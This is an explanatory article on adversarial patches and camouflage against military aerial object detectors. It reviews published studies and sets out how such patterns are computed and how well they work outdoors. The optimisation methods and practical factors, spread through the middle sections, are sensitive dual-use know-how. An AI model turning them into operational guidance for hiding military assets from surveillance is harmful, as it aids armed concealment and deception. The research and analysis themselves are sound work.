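# Published adversarial attacks on military vision systems: do they help rivals attack or defend?

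## What are adversarial attacks on vision systems, and what is counter-AI?

An adversarial attack is a change to a trained model's input, computed to make the model err. An opponent can rarely reach the image files of a drone or surveillance aircraft, so the change has to be something the camera can see, such as a printed sheet or a coat of paint. Researchers call an attack carried out on real objects a physical-world attack. They publish much of what they learn about these attacks, and any armed force can read the results.

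In a test in Australia, described in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) laid printed sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of cars in a car park and filmed them from a drone at 60 metres. A person watching the footage sees parked cars, some with a poster on the roof. Without the sheets, the car-finding software gave the cars scores above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the sheets on, two of them scored 0.315 and 0.396, and because the software ignored everything below 0.5, it missed both cars. In another scene, filmed from a tenth-floor balcony, printed strips on the ground around a car lowered its score from 0.914 to 0.288.

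The paper uses those single frames as illustrations, and the averages vary a lot more. Over the car-park footage, a blue car kept about a fifth of its normal score on average, while a white one kept three quarters, which is probably enough to stay above the cutoff in many frames.

Drones collect more footage than people can watch. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) expect software to search the images first and a human operator to confirm or reject what it finds. In that arrangement, the operator never sees a vehicle that the software misses, even one that any person would notice.

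### From scores to detections

An object detector is software that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a label and a confidence score. YOLOv3, the detector in the car-park test, lays three grids of different fineness over the image and proposes three boxes for every cell, producing thousands of boxes. Each box also gets an objectness score, which estimates how likely it is to contain any object. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, merges those that overlap heavily and reports what is left.

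Someone has to choose that threshold, and a lower one finds more vehicles but raises more false alarms. Adhikari and colleagues, a team from the Dutch research organisation TNO, the Dutch defence ministry and three universities, give an example with a row of jet fighters and a threshold of 0.4. When they pasted squares of random colour noise onto the jets, one jet scored 0.23 and went undetected, while the others scored between 0.45 and 0.78. With computed patterns instead, the scores fell to between 0.01 and 0.04, except for one at 0.14. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would have been enough to detect both of the Australian cars. To detect most of the jets, it would have to fall almost to zero, which would fill the screen with false alarms. The jets' patterns, however, existed only in an image file.

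Some detectors give only a confidence for each label, with no separate objectness score, so an attacker tries to lower that confidence instead. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, chose YOLOv3 partly because it reports the objectness score they want to lower, though they acknowledge that it is not the most recent choice.

### Which errors, and at what stage

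A detector can miss an object that is there or raise a false alarm about one that is not. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND Corporation report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, links misses to stealth and false alarms to deception, both old military aims. The deception works by taking up analysts' time, and enough false alarms may force them to ignore the software. An attack that causes misses can keep working for longer, because a miss leaves nothing on the screen to check and the object stays hidden until someone finds it by other means. A false alarm is exposed when someone checks it, and it gives the defender a new example to train on.

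A detector may also find the object but mislabel it. Adhikari and colleagues mention earlier work by Aurdal and colleagues, whose patches led an image classifier to label a military ship as civilian. In most of the work on vehicles and aircraft seen from above, the goal is to make the detector miss the object.

All these attacks act on a finished model in use. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls this evasion and separates it from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the examples or the model during training. Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell of the US Army Cyber Institute give an example of poisoning in an article for the Modern War Institute. An army paints a red star on its armoured vehicles in peacetime, wherever it expects an opponent to photograph them. The opponent trains a detector on the photographs, and the detector comes to rely on the star. When war begins, the army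 removes the stars, and it could even paint them on civilian vehicles. The army doesn't have to break into a computer, but it does have to guess which pictures the opponent will collect, and then wait. For evasion, an attacker only has to control what the camera sees on the day. Nearly all published patches and camouflage patterns are tools for evasion.

### Patches, camouflage and decoys

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that covers part of an object or scene. Adversarial camouflage covers most or all of an object's surface and has to work from many angles. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, treat the two as different threats because a roof decal is flat, small and removable, and can be made of adhesive vinyl. A camera looking straight down sees mostly roof, but a roof decal is not much use against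 a camera looking from the side, which sees doors and wheels.

Full-surface patterns are harder to test on real vehicles, and researchers have often used substitutes, so a "physical" test in this literature may not involve a full-size vehicle. Du and colleagues noted in 2021 that earlier work on whole cars had used simulators and, at most, toy cars. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100% success rate in a physical test, but the pattern was projected onto a 3D-printed model vehicle 18 centimetres long.

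Ordinary camouflage hides an object from people by covering it or blending it into its surroundings. A net hides a truck well, but an airliner or a ship is too large to cover quickly, and its outline may still show. An adversarial patch leaves most of the object in plain view and can be brightly colored, because it targets the way a particular kind of software turns pixels into scores.

But any sheet laid on an aircraft also hides part of it, so Adhikari and colleagues compared each patch with random noise of the same size to see how much of the effect came from the pattern. They used average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines how many planes a detector finds with how many of its alarms are false. They set the detector's results on untouched images as 100.

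| Patch, relative to the box around the plane | With random noise | With computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the width and height | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| A fifth of the width and height | 52.3 | 5.6 |

About half of the larger patch's effect came from simply covering what was beneath it, compared with roughly a tenth for the smaller patch. The pattern accounted for the rest. Shrestha and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison in 2026, using simulated images and printable patterns, and found that the pattern contributed much less against detectors. Most of the raw success came from having any object of that size on the roof, and the pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points. Without such a comparison, a success rate gives little indication of whether an attack is adversarial at all.

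A decoy imitates an object well enough to fool people as well as machines. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) mentions a Chinese company that advertises inflatable, full-scale radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. Making one requires no knowledge of the detector's software. An adversarial false alarm would instead be something like a flat pattern that a detector reports as a radar vehicle but a person would not mistake for one.

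The line between adversarial attacks and ordinary camouflage is not always clear. The Army Cyber Institute writers count it as evasion when an army repaints desert tanks in woodland colours because the opponent trained its detector on desert ones. The army computes no pattern in this case, but the repainted tank is out of distribution, meaning unlike the examples the model learned from. The stripes on some Russian military trucks may belong in the same category. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes computed patterns that, like ordinary camouflage, use the dominant colours of a scene to escape human observers as well as detectors.

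### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker uses full knowledge of the target model, including every parameter value, to compute the attack. Du and colleagues assumed this knowledge because it is the worst case for the defender, and because some detectors come from open-source code that an attacker can also download.

A black-box attack is made without access to the target model. The attacker typically builds a substitute model, computes the pattern against it, and hopes the pattern also works on the real target.

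Transfer means that an attack computed on one model also works against a different model. Every attack built on a substitute model depends on transfer, and so does a pattern copied from someone else's paper.

### A short history

Research on adversarial attacks began with image files. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered photographs by amounts too small to notice and got a leading network of the time to label a set of them as ostriches. Many such images also fooled networks trained on other pictures. In 2017 Brown and colleagues introduced a conspicuous patch that could be printed and placed in almost any scene, and in 2019 Thys and colleagues printed a pattern that hid the person holding it from a detector. The Dutch study of 2020 applied the idea to military aircraft seen from above, though only in image files, and the Australian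 car tests followed a year later. The models attacked in these studies are now outdated. Thys and colleagues attacked YOLOv2, and by 2021 Du and colleagues had reported that patches made for it did poorly against its successor, YOLOv3. The field has since grown considerably. NIST put the number of papers on attacks against machine learning, of which vision is one part, at more than 11,000 between 2021 and July 2024.

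### Counter-AI

Counter-AI means military measures to defeat an opponent's AI systems and to protect one's own from the same measures. It covers much more than patterns on vehicles. According to Defense One, Chinese military writers divide the opponent's AI into three targets: data, algorithms and computing power. Attacks on data include changing how a vehicle looks to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and feeding the opponent corrupted examples. Attacks on algorithms include crafted inputs that exploit a model's weak points. Attacks on computing power range from flooding the airwaves with noise to missile strikes on data centres. To protect their own systems, Chinese commanders train their people to notice when their machines are wrong, and in 2023 an air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills.

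Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, uses the same three targets. The attacks it lists include stealing a model's parameters, poisoning its training data, blinding or spoofing sensors, and cutting the links that carry data. Kunertova judges the human operator more vulnerable than any of the three targets. A former head of digital transformation at the CIA, writing in The Cipher Brief in 2025, also wants counter-AI to have a defensive and an offensive side. The offensive side in that essay consists of teams that attack their own country's systems to find the faults first, which takes the same skill as attacking a rival's systems.

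### What a paper gives its readers

"Publishing an attack" can mean quite different things, and a paper may contain any of these:

- An idea, such as laying the pattern on the ground around a car so that the driver only has to park in the right place. One sentence is enough to pass it on.
- A method: the steps and formulas for computing a pattern, which a competent reader can repeat against another detector.
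- Code that carries out the method. Du and colleagues put theirs online together with their data.
- A finished pattern. Anyone with a large printer can copy it, but it was computed for one detector and may do nothing to the next.
- A dataset of labelled images. The Dutch team used a public collection of about 2,800 aerial and satellite images, equally suitable for training a detector and for working out how to beat one.
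- Model weights, the parameters a model has learned. The Dutch team started from a detector that somebody else had already trained on those images, which gave them a white-box target for free. Computing each patch then took about 30 hours on a single graphics card.

Attackers and defenders can both use everything on this list. In the paper that started the field, Szegedy and colleagues also added their altered images to a network's training data, and its error rate on handwritten digits fell below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a comparable network trained without them. These figures measure ordinary mistakes, not resistance to attack. The Dutch team expected attack and defence to develop "hand in hand" and was already building a tool to warn operators of suspicious patterns. Zhang and colleagues advise the Pentagon to follow the literature closely, as its rivals also can, because most new attacks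 on AI, unlike cyberattacks, appear openly in academic papers.

Any army that flies drones also has vehicles to hide from its opponents' drones, so the same paper can help it both defeat an opponent's detectors and harden its own. Hardening means changing the model, its training or the system around it so that attacks succeed less often. The question is which use gains more from publication, and the answer may differ between an army that relies heavily on automated surveillance and one that mostly needs to hide from it.

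## How is an adversarial pattern computed and made to work on a real object?

An object detector turns pixel colours into scores through a long series of arithmetic steps. Every step can be differentiated, so a researcher can calculate how much making each pixel of a pattern in the image slightly redder or darker would raise or lower the score. Together, these values form the gradient. To compute an adversarial pattern, the researcher starts with random colours, shifts every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the score, runs the detector again and repeats this thousands of times. Engineers train detectors in much the same way, but they adjust the detector's parameters instead of part of the picture.

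*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes a method that later work on aerial images has copied closely. The researchers wanted a sheet about 40 centimetres square that would hide the person holding it from the detector YOLOv2. They ran YOLOv2 over ordinary photographs to find the pedestrians, then repeatedly pasted the current pattern onto every person, fed the altered photographs back in and used the gradient to adjust the pattern. Because the detector located the people, nobody had to label the photographs by hand, so any footage will do. The researchers presumed, but did not test, that footage of the attacker's intended location would work better than a general collection.

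They also had to choose which score to lower. With a random-noise sheet on each person, the detector still found 87% of the people it had found before. A pattern that lowered only the score for the label "person" reduced this to 78%, one that lowered the product of the label and objectness scores reduced it to 39%, and one that lowered only the objectness score reduced it to 26%. Lowering the label score tends to push the detector towards some other label. One pattern made this way came to resemble a teddy bear, both to the eye and to the detector, and such a pattern is less likely to work on a detector that has no teddy bear label. A mislabelled person also still appears in a box on the operator's screen.

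### One pattern for many views

A pattern computed on a single image often stops working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by putting the movement into the computation. Their method, expectation over transformation, lowers the average score over a whole range of random changes instead of the score for one picture. A 2019 review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, credits it with opening up research on attacks that work on physical objects. Combined with the terms that Thys and colleagues used for printing, the general objective is:

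$$\min_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\big[\,S(x,\,t(P))\,\big] \;+\; \alpha\,N(P) \;+\; \beta\,V(P)$$

- *P* is the pattern, and "min" stands for the search for the *P* that makes the whole expression as small as possible.
- *x* is an image drawn from a collection of scenes that contain the object.
- *t* is a random change drawn from a range that the researcher chooses: rotation, size, brightness, camera noise, viewing angle. *t(P)* is the pattern as the camera would see it after that change.
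- *S* is the detector's score for the object with the altered pattern in the picture, often the highest objectness score in the image.
- The symbol 𝔼, for expectation, is the average over all draws of *x* and *t*. Nobody can compute it exactly, so each step uses a small random sample.
- *N(P)* is large when the pattern has colours that a printer cannot produce, and *V(P)* is large when neighbouring pixels differ sharply. The weights α and β set how much these two terms count against the score.

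A toy example with invented numbers shows what the averaging does. The detector reports an object when its score is at least 0.5, and the camera may view the object from above or from the side.

| Invented scores | From above | From the side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern tuned to the view from above | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.475 |
| Pattern tuned to both views | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.425 |

The first pattern looks far better when tested only from above, but the detector finds the object once the camera moves to the side. The second pattern never gets the score very low, but the detector misses the object from both angles. A drone circling a vehicle sees it from both angles and may need to detect it only once.

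The second pattern ranks slightly better under the objective here. If the first pattern scored 0.70 from the side instead of 0.85, its average would drop to 0.40 and it would rank better, even though the detector would still find the object from the side. So a low average doesn't guarantee that the object stays hidden in every view.

Shrestha and colleagues measured this trade-off in simulated aerial images, attacking a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Separate printable patterns computed for each of 24 frames succeeded in all 24. A single printable pattern computed to work across every vehicle, height and position succeeded in 42% of the frames. The single-frame patterns made the model lose 26% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal, compared with 3% for the shared pattern, whose effect was mostly limited to the area under the decal. Nobody could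 use the single-frame patterns in practice, because the attacker would need the opponent's photograph before printing the decal that appears in it. Shrestha and colleagues therefore warn against comparing striking pictures from the two kinds of attack.

Expectation over transformation can still give strong results when the object and the task are favourable. Athalye and colleagues used it to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that an image classifier would label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from many angles, the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice. A baseball coloured to be classified as an espresso did less well, with 59 espresso labels and 10 correct ones. These were close-up photographs of small objects, and a classifier only has to label what is in the picture. The researchers also found that, in general, a pattern must alter the object's appearance more to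 withstand a wider range of changes.

### Choosing the range of changes

The range of transformations in *t* visibly affects the finished pattern. Thys and colleagues rotated their pattern by at most 20 degrees, since people mostly stand upright. Aircraft seen from above can point in any direction, so Adhikari and colleagues rotated theirs through the full circle, and the finished patterns consist mostly of rings. Otherwise, they used the same three-part formula as Thys and colleagues.

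A pattern also works less well outside the range it was made for. When the Dutch team tested its large patch at the size of the small one, the patch's lead over random noise fell from 47 points of average precision to 24.

Woo and Lee added simulated fog, rain, snow and changes of light to the training of their patterns, and concluded that it didn't help. For strips laid around a car, patterns trained without weather lowered the objectness score by 86% on average, and patterns trained with it by 79%. But average precision fell further with the weather-trained strips, from 56 on clean images to 4.9, compared with 7.5 for the ordinary strips. The two measures disagree in the same way for roof patches. Whether to include weather in the computation seems to be an open question, at least on this evidence, which comes from image files with artificial weather.

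An army that wants to hide its own trucks can fill in much of the objective because it knows the trucks and can measure the printer or the paint. It has to estimate the opponent's camera, altitude and angle, which determine *t*. For *S*, it needs the opponent's detector or a substitute, and a published formula can't provide the opponent's detector.

### Printable colours and smooth patterns

The printability term *N(P)* adds up the distance between each pixel's colour and the nearest colour on a list that a printer can produce. It is zero if every colour in the pattern is on the list. The smoothness term *V(P)*, known as total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is zero for a plain sheet and very high for random speckle. Both terms are penalties, so the optimization may still use a colour that is not on the list or a sharp edge if that lowers the detector's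 score by enough.

Woo and Lee found that a moderate smoothness term made their pattern more effective in image files, even though the term restricts the search and the pattern didn't have to be printed. The pattern lowered the objectness score by 33% without the term, by about 80% with a moderate weight on it, and by only 47% with a very heavy weight, because the pattern had turned into almost a single colour. The speckled pattern produced without the term probably did badly because fine detail averages out whenever the software shrinks the image, while larger blotches remain. Woo and Lee attribute its weaker result to a lack of regular structure.

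The same averaging happens in a drone's camera. Shrestha and colleagues worked with a decal two metres wide, stored as a grid of 256 by 256 squares. At the height they assumed, one pixel of the aerial image covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so the whole decal is only about 36 pixels across and each pixel blends roughly seven squares in each direction. They therefore blurred the pattern during the computation so that the optimized pattern wouldn't depend on detail the camera couldn't record.

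Researchers usually limit a pattern to a generic set of printable colours. Shrestha and colleagues instead printed a chart of 216 colours on their own printer and scanned it. The printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than requested. They then computed patterns from the generic set and from the measured set, keeping all other settings identical. Although duller, the measured colours made the attack stronger against three of six ordinary segmentation models, by between half a percentage point and twelve points. They made it about twelve points weaker against a seventh model, which looks for whatever a text prompt describes, and one or two points weaker against two of four detectors. The other models showed no clear difference.

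They tested eleven more palettes but found no explanation. More vivid colours didn't help beyond a certain level, and the success rate showed no trend with the number of colours. Three random palettes that matched the printer's in number, lightness and vividness, but not in hue, had success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6% against the same model. So the particular hues matter, but nobody has established why. This limits the value of a finished pattern in a paper, because someone who prints it from the image file gets whatever colours their own printer substitutes. They would do better to measure the printer's colours and compute a new pattern.

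Making a pattern look ordinary weakens it more than making it printable does. Adhikari and colleagues penalized bright colours, hoping to make their patch harder for people and automatic defences to spot, but the patch lost most of its advantage over noise. Shrestha and colleagues combined the blurring, smoothness and colour limits with a requirement that the decal stay close to an ordinary cargo marking. For a decal 1.2 metres wide, the success rate against one segmentation model fell from 4.2% to 0.1%. The optimization could adjust 196,608 values without these limits, but only 378 with them.

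Even a pattern that satisfies every term has been tested only against simulated changes. *AdvScene* (2026) notes that these terms improve how researchers make patches but don't settle how to evaluate them. It proposes testing a finished patch by keeping it fixed while varying the view of a reconstructed real scene. Outdoor trials are harder still and often produce weaker results.

### Covering a whole vehicle

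For a flat sheet, *t(P)* is simple geometry, because the sheet just looks smaller, rotated or squashed. Paint on a whole truck bends around corners, falls into shadow and is hidden on the far side. To predict what the camera would see, the attacker needs a 3D model of the vehicle and a renderer, which is a program that draws the model from any angle. The pattern becomes a texture, a flat image that the renderer wraps around the model.

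The renderer also has to be differentiable, so that one can calculate how each pixel in the image depends on each point of the texture. Athalye and colleagues had shown that this is easy in a basic renderer because, once the pose and lighting are fixed, every pixel is a weighted sum of texture points plus a constant. The gradient of the detector's score can then be calculated with respect to the texture. Current methods render the object from many angles and optimize the texture against all of them, according to *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025). *FCA* (2021) was an early example for entire cars. It used a neural renderer to apply the texture to a car model, placed the car in a realistic driving simulator and adjusted the texture by gradient descent.

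Even when the whole surface of a vehicle is available, the optimization tends to concentrate the effective parts of the pattern on the front and rear, which leaves the sides weak, according to *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026). The paper counters this by repeatedly hiding parts of the pattern during the computation, so that the rest has to work without them. *AdvTiles* (2026) addresses a similar weakness in clothing, where folds can break up a large pattern, by building the pattern from small tiles that each have their own adjustable values.

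### Relightable models and hard views

Most of this work uses driving simulators, in which the cars and lighting are simplified. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simulated car with a reconstruction made from photographs by 3D Gaussian splatting. This technique represents an object as many soft, partly transparent coloured blobs and adjusts their position, shape and colour until the rendered object matches photographs taken from several sides. The rendering is fast, realistic and differentiable. An army can easily photograph its own vehicles, so it would no longer need a detailed digital model of each one.

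In ordinary splatting, each blob's colour depends on the direction of view, because the method stores the lighting and the surface colour together. When the optimization adjusts those colours, it can give the car one pattern from the left and a different one from the right, which no paint can do. Lou and colleagues therefore store the surface's own colour, roughness and metallic quality separately from the lighting. A lighting model then works out how the surface looks in sun or shade. The optimization changes only the surface colour, which is the part a painter controls. A separate image-generating model adjusts the background to match the new light.

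Their other change addresses the weakness in the toy example, where a pattern does well on average but fails from one view. Lou and colleagues found that three earlier methods failed from similar angles, which they attribute to the vehicle's shape and the parts without camouflage. Ordinary averaging treats all views equally, and the easy ones dominate the early steps. The new method keeps a running difficulty score *s* for each combination of angle, distance and light, and picks combinations with probability proportional to exp(*s*/τ). A smaller τ makes it pick hard views more often. In the toy example, with scores of 0.10 from above and 0.70 from the side, it would pick the side view about 95% of the time with τ = 0.2. The computation then comes close to minimizing the worst score instead of the average.

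Lou and colleagues first compared the methods in a simulator, on six detectors, five of which they had not used to compute the pattern. They report average precision at a fixed standard of overlap between the detector's box and the true one:

| Car in the simulator | Average precision, six detectors |
|---|---|
| No camouflage | 61 |
| *FCA*, from 2021 | 48 |
| Best earlier method | 13 |
| *R-PGA* | 7 |
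| *R-PGA* without separate lighting | 13 |
| *R-PGA* without the preference for hard views | 10 |

Both changes helped, and the separation of light from colour helped more.

*R-PGA* was tested physically with stickers on a 1:24 scale model car, which lowered YOLOv3's average precision from 91 to 28. The paper reports a six-point lead over the best competing method, but its own table includes a 2023 method at 33, which reduces the lead to about four and a half points. Its clearer advantage is that it works more consistently across lighting conditions. The camouflage from the 2025 gradient-calibration paper lowered average precision to 23 in normal light but only to 82 in low light, where the car was nearly as easy to detect as without camouflage. *R-PGA* lowered it to 18 in normal light and 36 in low light. The camera was 20 to 50 centimetres from the model, equivalent to 5 to 12 metres from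 a real car, so the test is closer to another driver's view than to a drone's.

### Camouflage by image editing

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, Florida State University and the US Army Research Laboratory, describes a method that starts from real photographs and uses an image-generating model to repaint the vehicle in them. The researchers argue that methods based on 3D meshes need exact geometry, camera positions and lighting, which are usually available only in simulators, and that simulators offer few vehicles and scenes.

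The objective has a term for each requirement the repainted vehicle must meet, much as a patch's objective has terms for printability and smoothness. One term compares the vehicle's lightness before and after repainting, which keeps its shape and shading recognizable. Another pulls its colours and textures towards those of a reference area. The attack term rewards the model when the detector treats the vehicle as background. The researchers train the model in two stages, first without a detector and then with one. They add another term in the second stage because the colours otherwise drift from the reference as the attack improves.

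The reference area can be the ground right beside the vehicle, which gives the closest match but would mean repainting whenever the vehicle moves. It can also be something common in that kind of scene, such as trees for cars in a car park. On aerial photographs from New Zealand, matching the adjacent ground lowered one detector's average precision from 98 to 18, and matching a common feature lowered it to 28. With another detector, the figures were 14 for the adjacent ground and 11 for the common feature, so the common feature, which is more practical, isn't clearly less effective.

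The method is also meant to fool people. In a survey, participants were asked which vehicle best matched a reference area. They chose the method's images over those of two older methods in 53% of comparisons when the reference was the immediate surroundings, and in 85% when it was a common feature of the scene. Nobody measured whether people searching the image would overlook the vehicle, which a military user would need to know.

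A pattern that looks realistic in a photograph also won't necessarily look realistic on a vehicle. The method uses no 3D model and doesn't account for changes in viewpoint, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't separate a surface's colour from the light falling on it. It produces an edited picture of a vehicle from one side, which someone would still have to turn into a single paint scheme that works from every side. The 3D methods are designed to solve that problem.

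## How well do published attacks work outdoors against aerial detectors?

In a 2020 Dutch study, Adhikari and colleagues tested adversarial patches against a detector of military aircraft, but only in image files. They pasted the patches onto planes in pictures from Google Earth and satellites, then ran the detector YOLOv2 on 850 test images. When they set its threshold so that one alarm in five was false, the larger patch hid every plane. That patch was a fifth as wide as the box around the plane, so a jet with a box 15 metres wide would need a patch three metres wide.

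A patch on the ground beside the plane would be easier to lay out but was much less effective. It lowered average precision only to 83, compared with 99 for random noise in the same place. Two very small patches were no more effective than one small patch of about the same total area.

The team had not yet tried a printed patch on a real aircraft. It expected a similar effect because the computation already included rotation, noise and changes of contrast, and because printed patterns had hidden people from cameras. But those tests took place at ground level and fairly close range, where a camera records a pattern in far more detail than a drone does from 100 metres up.

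### RAND's Jeep in the desert

RAND researchers hired a photographer to film a Jeep Wrangler from a drone as it drove around a desert property in Kern County, California. Zhang and colleagues describe the test in their RAND report. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) appears to give a fuller account of the same filming. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University where a co-author worked, also published the paper.

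The targets were three copies of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. The researchers had trained each copy further on a different set of overhead images: satellite pictures with 60 kinds of object, aerial pictures of cars, and drone photographs of a Humvee in the California desert. None had a label for a Jeep, but without a patch, all three drew a box around the Jeep in most frames. The copy trained on satellite pictures often labelled it a building.

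The attacks were white-box, with a separate pair of patches computed for each copy. The method, by Lee and Kolter, raises the detector's total error instead of lowering the objectness score. A patch made this way fills up with false alarms and, when it works well, also stops the detector from reporting real objects nearby. The researchers first pasted the patches into test images. These are the results for the larger patches:

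| Average precision / average recall | Untouched images | Random patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite copy | 5 / 12 | 3 / 7 | 2 / 3 |
| Aerial copy | 45 / 62 | 27 / 38 | 0 / 1 |
| Humvee copy | 71 / 77 | 71 / 76 | 2 / 73 |

Zhang and colleagues report detection rates of nearly zero for all three copies. That is true of average precision, but average recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, fell only from 77 to 73 for the Humvee. The detector still found the Humvee almost as often as before, and precision collapsed because of all the false boxes around it. Even in image files, this patch worked more like a decoy than like camouflage. The satellite copy was already weak before the attack, scoring 5 compared with 28 for the winning entry in a public competition on the same images.

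The researchers then printed two patches on matte sheets four feet (1.2 metres) square, and others on office paper and fabric. They attached patches to the Jeep and laid some along its route. The drone recorded 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres), in strong sun. The Jeep's surfaces produced glare, its wheels raised dust, and trees sometimes hid part of it.

Zhang and colleagues report some effect up to a height of about 100 feet (30 metres). In their sample frames from that height, the detector drew two boxes on the Jeep instead of one. Higher up, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern clearly, and the effect disappeared. Hartnett and colleagues, however, could not find one frame in which a patch worked as intended, and they call the physical attacks entirely ineffective. The two accounts are compatible if splitting the Jeep into two boxes doesn't count as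 success. It shouldn't count when the goal is to hide a vehicle, because two boxes still show the operator where to look.

The researchers also checked whether they had made a mistake. When they photographed the printed patches close up with a phone, the detector reported false alarms inside them, so printing had not destroyed the pattern. When they pasted a patch digitally into the desert footage, it worked too, so the desert was not the problem. But in a phone photo of the whole Jeep with several patches attached, the patches had no effect.

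The researchers suspected that the change in scale explained the desert result. In one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect completely, as did shrinking the background instead. The change in the desert was far greater. Each pixel of the satellite images covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide corresponds to a sheet 48 metres wide, but the researchers printed it 1.2 metres wide, one-fortieth of that width. They had computed one patch with random resizing, but only between half and double size, and the resizing made no noticeable difference.

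Zhang and colleagues conclude that an army would need patches at least the size of football fields, which only a fixed site could use. That seems right for patterns computed at satellite scale, but much less so for patterns computed at the size the camera will see.

The test also wasn't a very good measure of how well a patch hides a vehicle. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that a patch that triggers many false alarms makes little sense on the vehicle it is supposed to hide, and that they put it there for convenience. They also argue that a patch is a serious threat only if it works about as well as cheap alternatives such as ordinary camouflage and decoys, but they did not test those alternatives.

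### The Australian cars and the study of June 2026

The Australian researchers had already filmed real cars with printed sheets in 2021 and recorded clear drops in the detector's scores. Both tests were white-box and used sheets of similar size, but they differed in most other ways:

| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
| Aim of the computation | Lower the highest objectness score | Raise the detector's total error |
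| Images used to compute the pattern | Photographs of the test sites | Existing collections from elsewhere |
| Size of the pattern in those images | Close to its real size | Up to 40 times its real size |
| Random changes | Size, rotation, brightness, contrast, noise | None, except size for one patch |
| Camera height | 40 and 60 metres | Mostly about 120 metres |

Most of these differences made the Australians' task easier. They computed their patterns from several hundred photographs of the street and car park where they later filmed, taken from the same heights as the footage. An army could also photograph its own truck park, but it would have to guess the height of the opponent's drone.

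The outdoor scores in Woo and Lee's June 2026 study are probably earlier measurements by Du and colleagues. The study's table of outdoor results cites Du and colleagues, and the sites, heights and sheet sizes are the same in both studies. So the new evidence from 2026 is probably digital.

Woo and Lee use one metric for image files and another for outdoor footage. The average objectness reduction rate compares the same car in the same image with and without the patch. If *s* is the score without the patch and *ŝ* the score with it, the reduction for that car is (*s* − *ŝ*)/*s*, and the metric is the average over all cars. A higher value means a stronger attack. Nobody can film the same moment twice, once with a printed sheet and once without, so outdoors they use the objectness score ratio:

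$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{average score over frames with the sheet}}{\text{average score over frames without it}}$$

Here a lower value means a stronger attack. A ratio of 0.25 corresponds only roughly to a 75% reduction. For example, if a patch lowers one car's score from 0.9 to 0.09 and another's from 0.5 to 0.4, the average reduction is 55%, but the ratio is 0.35, which looks like a 65% reduction.

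With that caution, the digital and outdoor results can be set side by side. The outdoor figures are for two parked cars on the street, in sunshine:

| Placement | Reduction in image files | As an approximate ratio | Ratio outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet on the roof | 72.59% | 0.27 | 0.25 and 0.29 |
| Strips around the car | 85.51% | 0.14 | 0.43 and 0.75 |

The strips were the most effective placement in image files but clearly less effective than the roof sheet outdoors. The roof sheet worked almost as well outdoors as it did in image files, so digital results don't always overstate how well a printed pattern works. The comparison is imperfect because the printed patterns probably came from the earlier study and the digital ones from the later study.

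Woo and Lee attribute the difference to position. A roof sheet stays in the same place on the car as it moves. Strips on the ground have to be positioned correctly relative to the car, and a small placement error, a change of viewpoint or a partly blocked view can stop them working. The strips were also only 20 centimetres wide, compared with 84 centimetres for the narrower side of the roof sheet, so a camera would lose their detail sooner.

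The roof sheets worked less well in the car park, where a drone filmed from 60 metres and the three ratios were 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75. The range for roof sheets in the study's abstract, 0.197 to 0.343, covers only the street results.

The outdoor table also doesn't show how much of the effect came from the pattern, because it has no results for a sheet of random colours. In image files, such a sheet on the roof lowered the score by 29% and cut average precision from 56 to 20. The car that kept three quarters of its score outdoors had a smaller drop than that, so any poster of the same size might have lowered its score at least as much.

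An average score also doesn't show how often the detector finds the car. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a patch succeeds in 99% of video frames, at 30 frames per second the detector would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. The calculation treats each frame as an independent chance, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the detections would probably come in bursts with longer gaps between them.

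### Finding the patch instead of the vehicle

A patch that hides a vehicle from one detector can reveal it to another that looks for patches. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (Van Etten, 2022) reports only digital tests of this, run at IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies.

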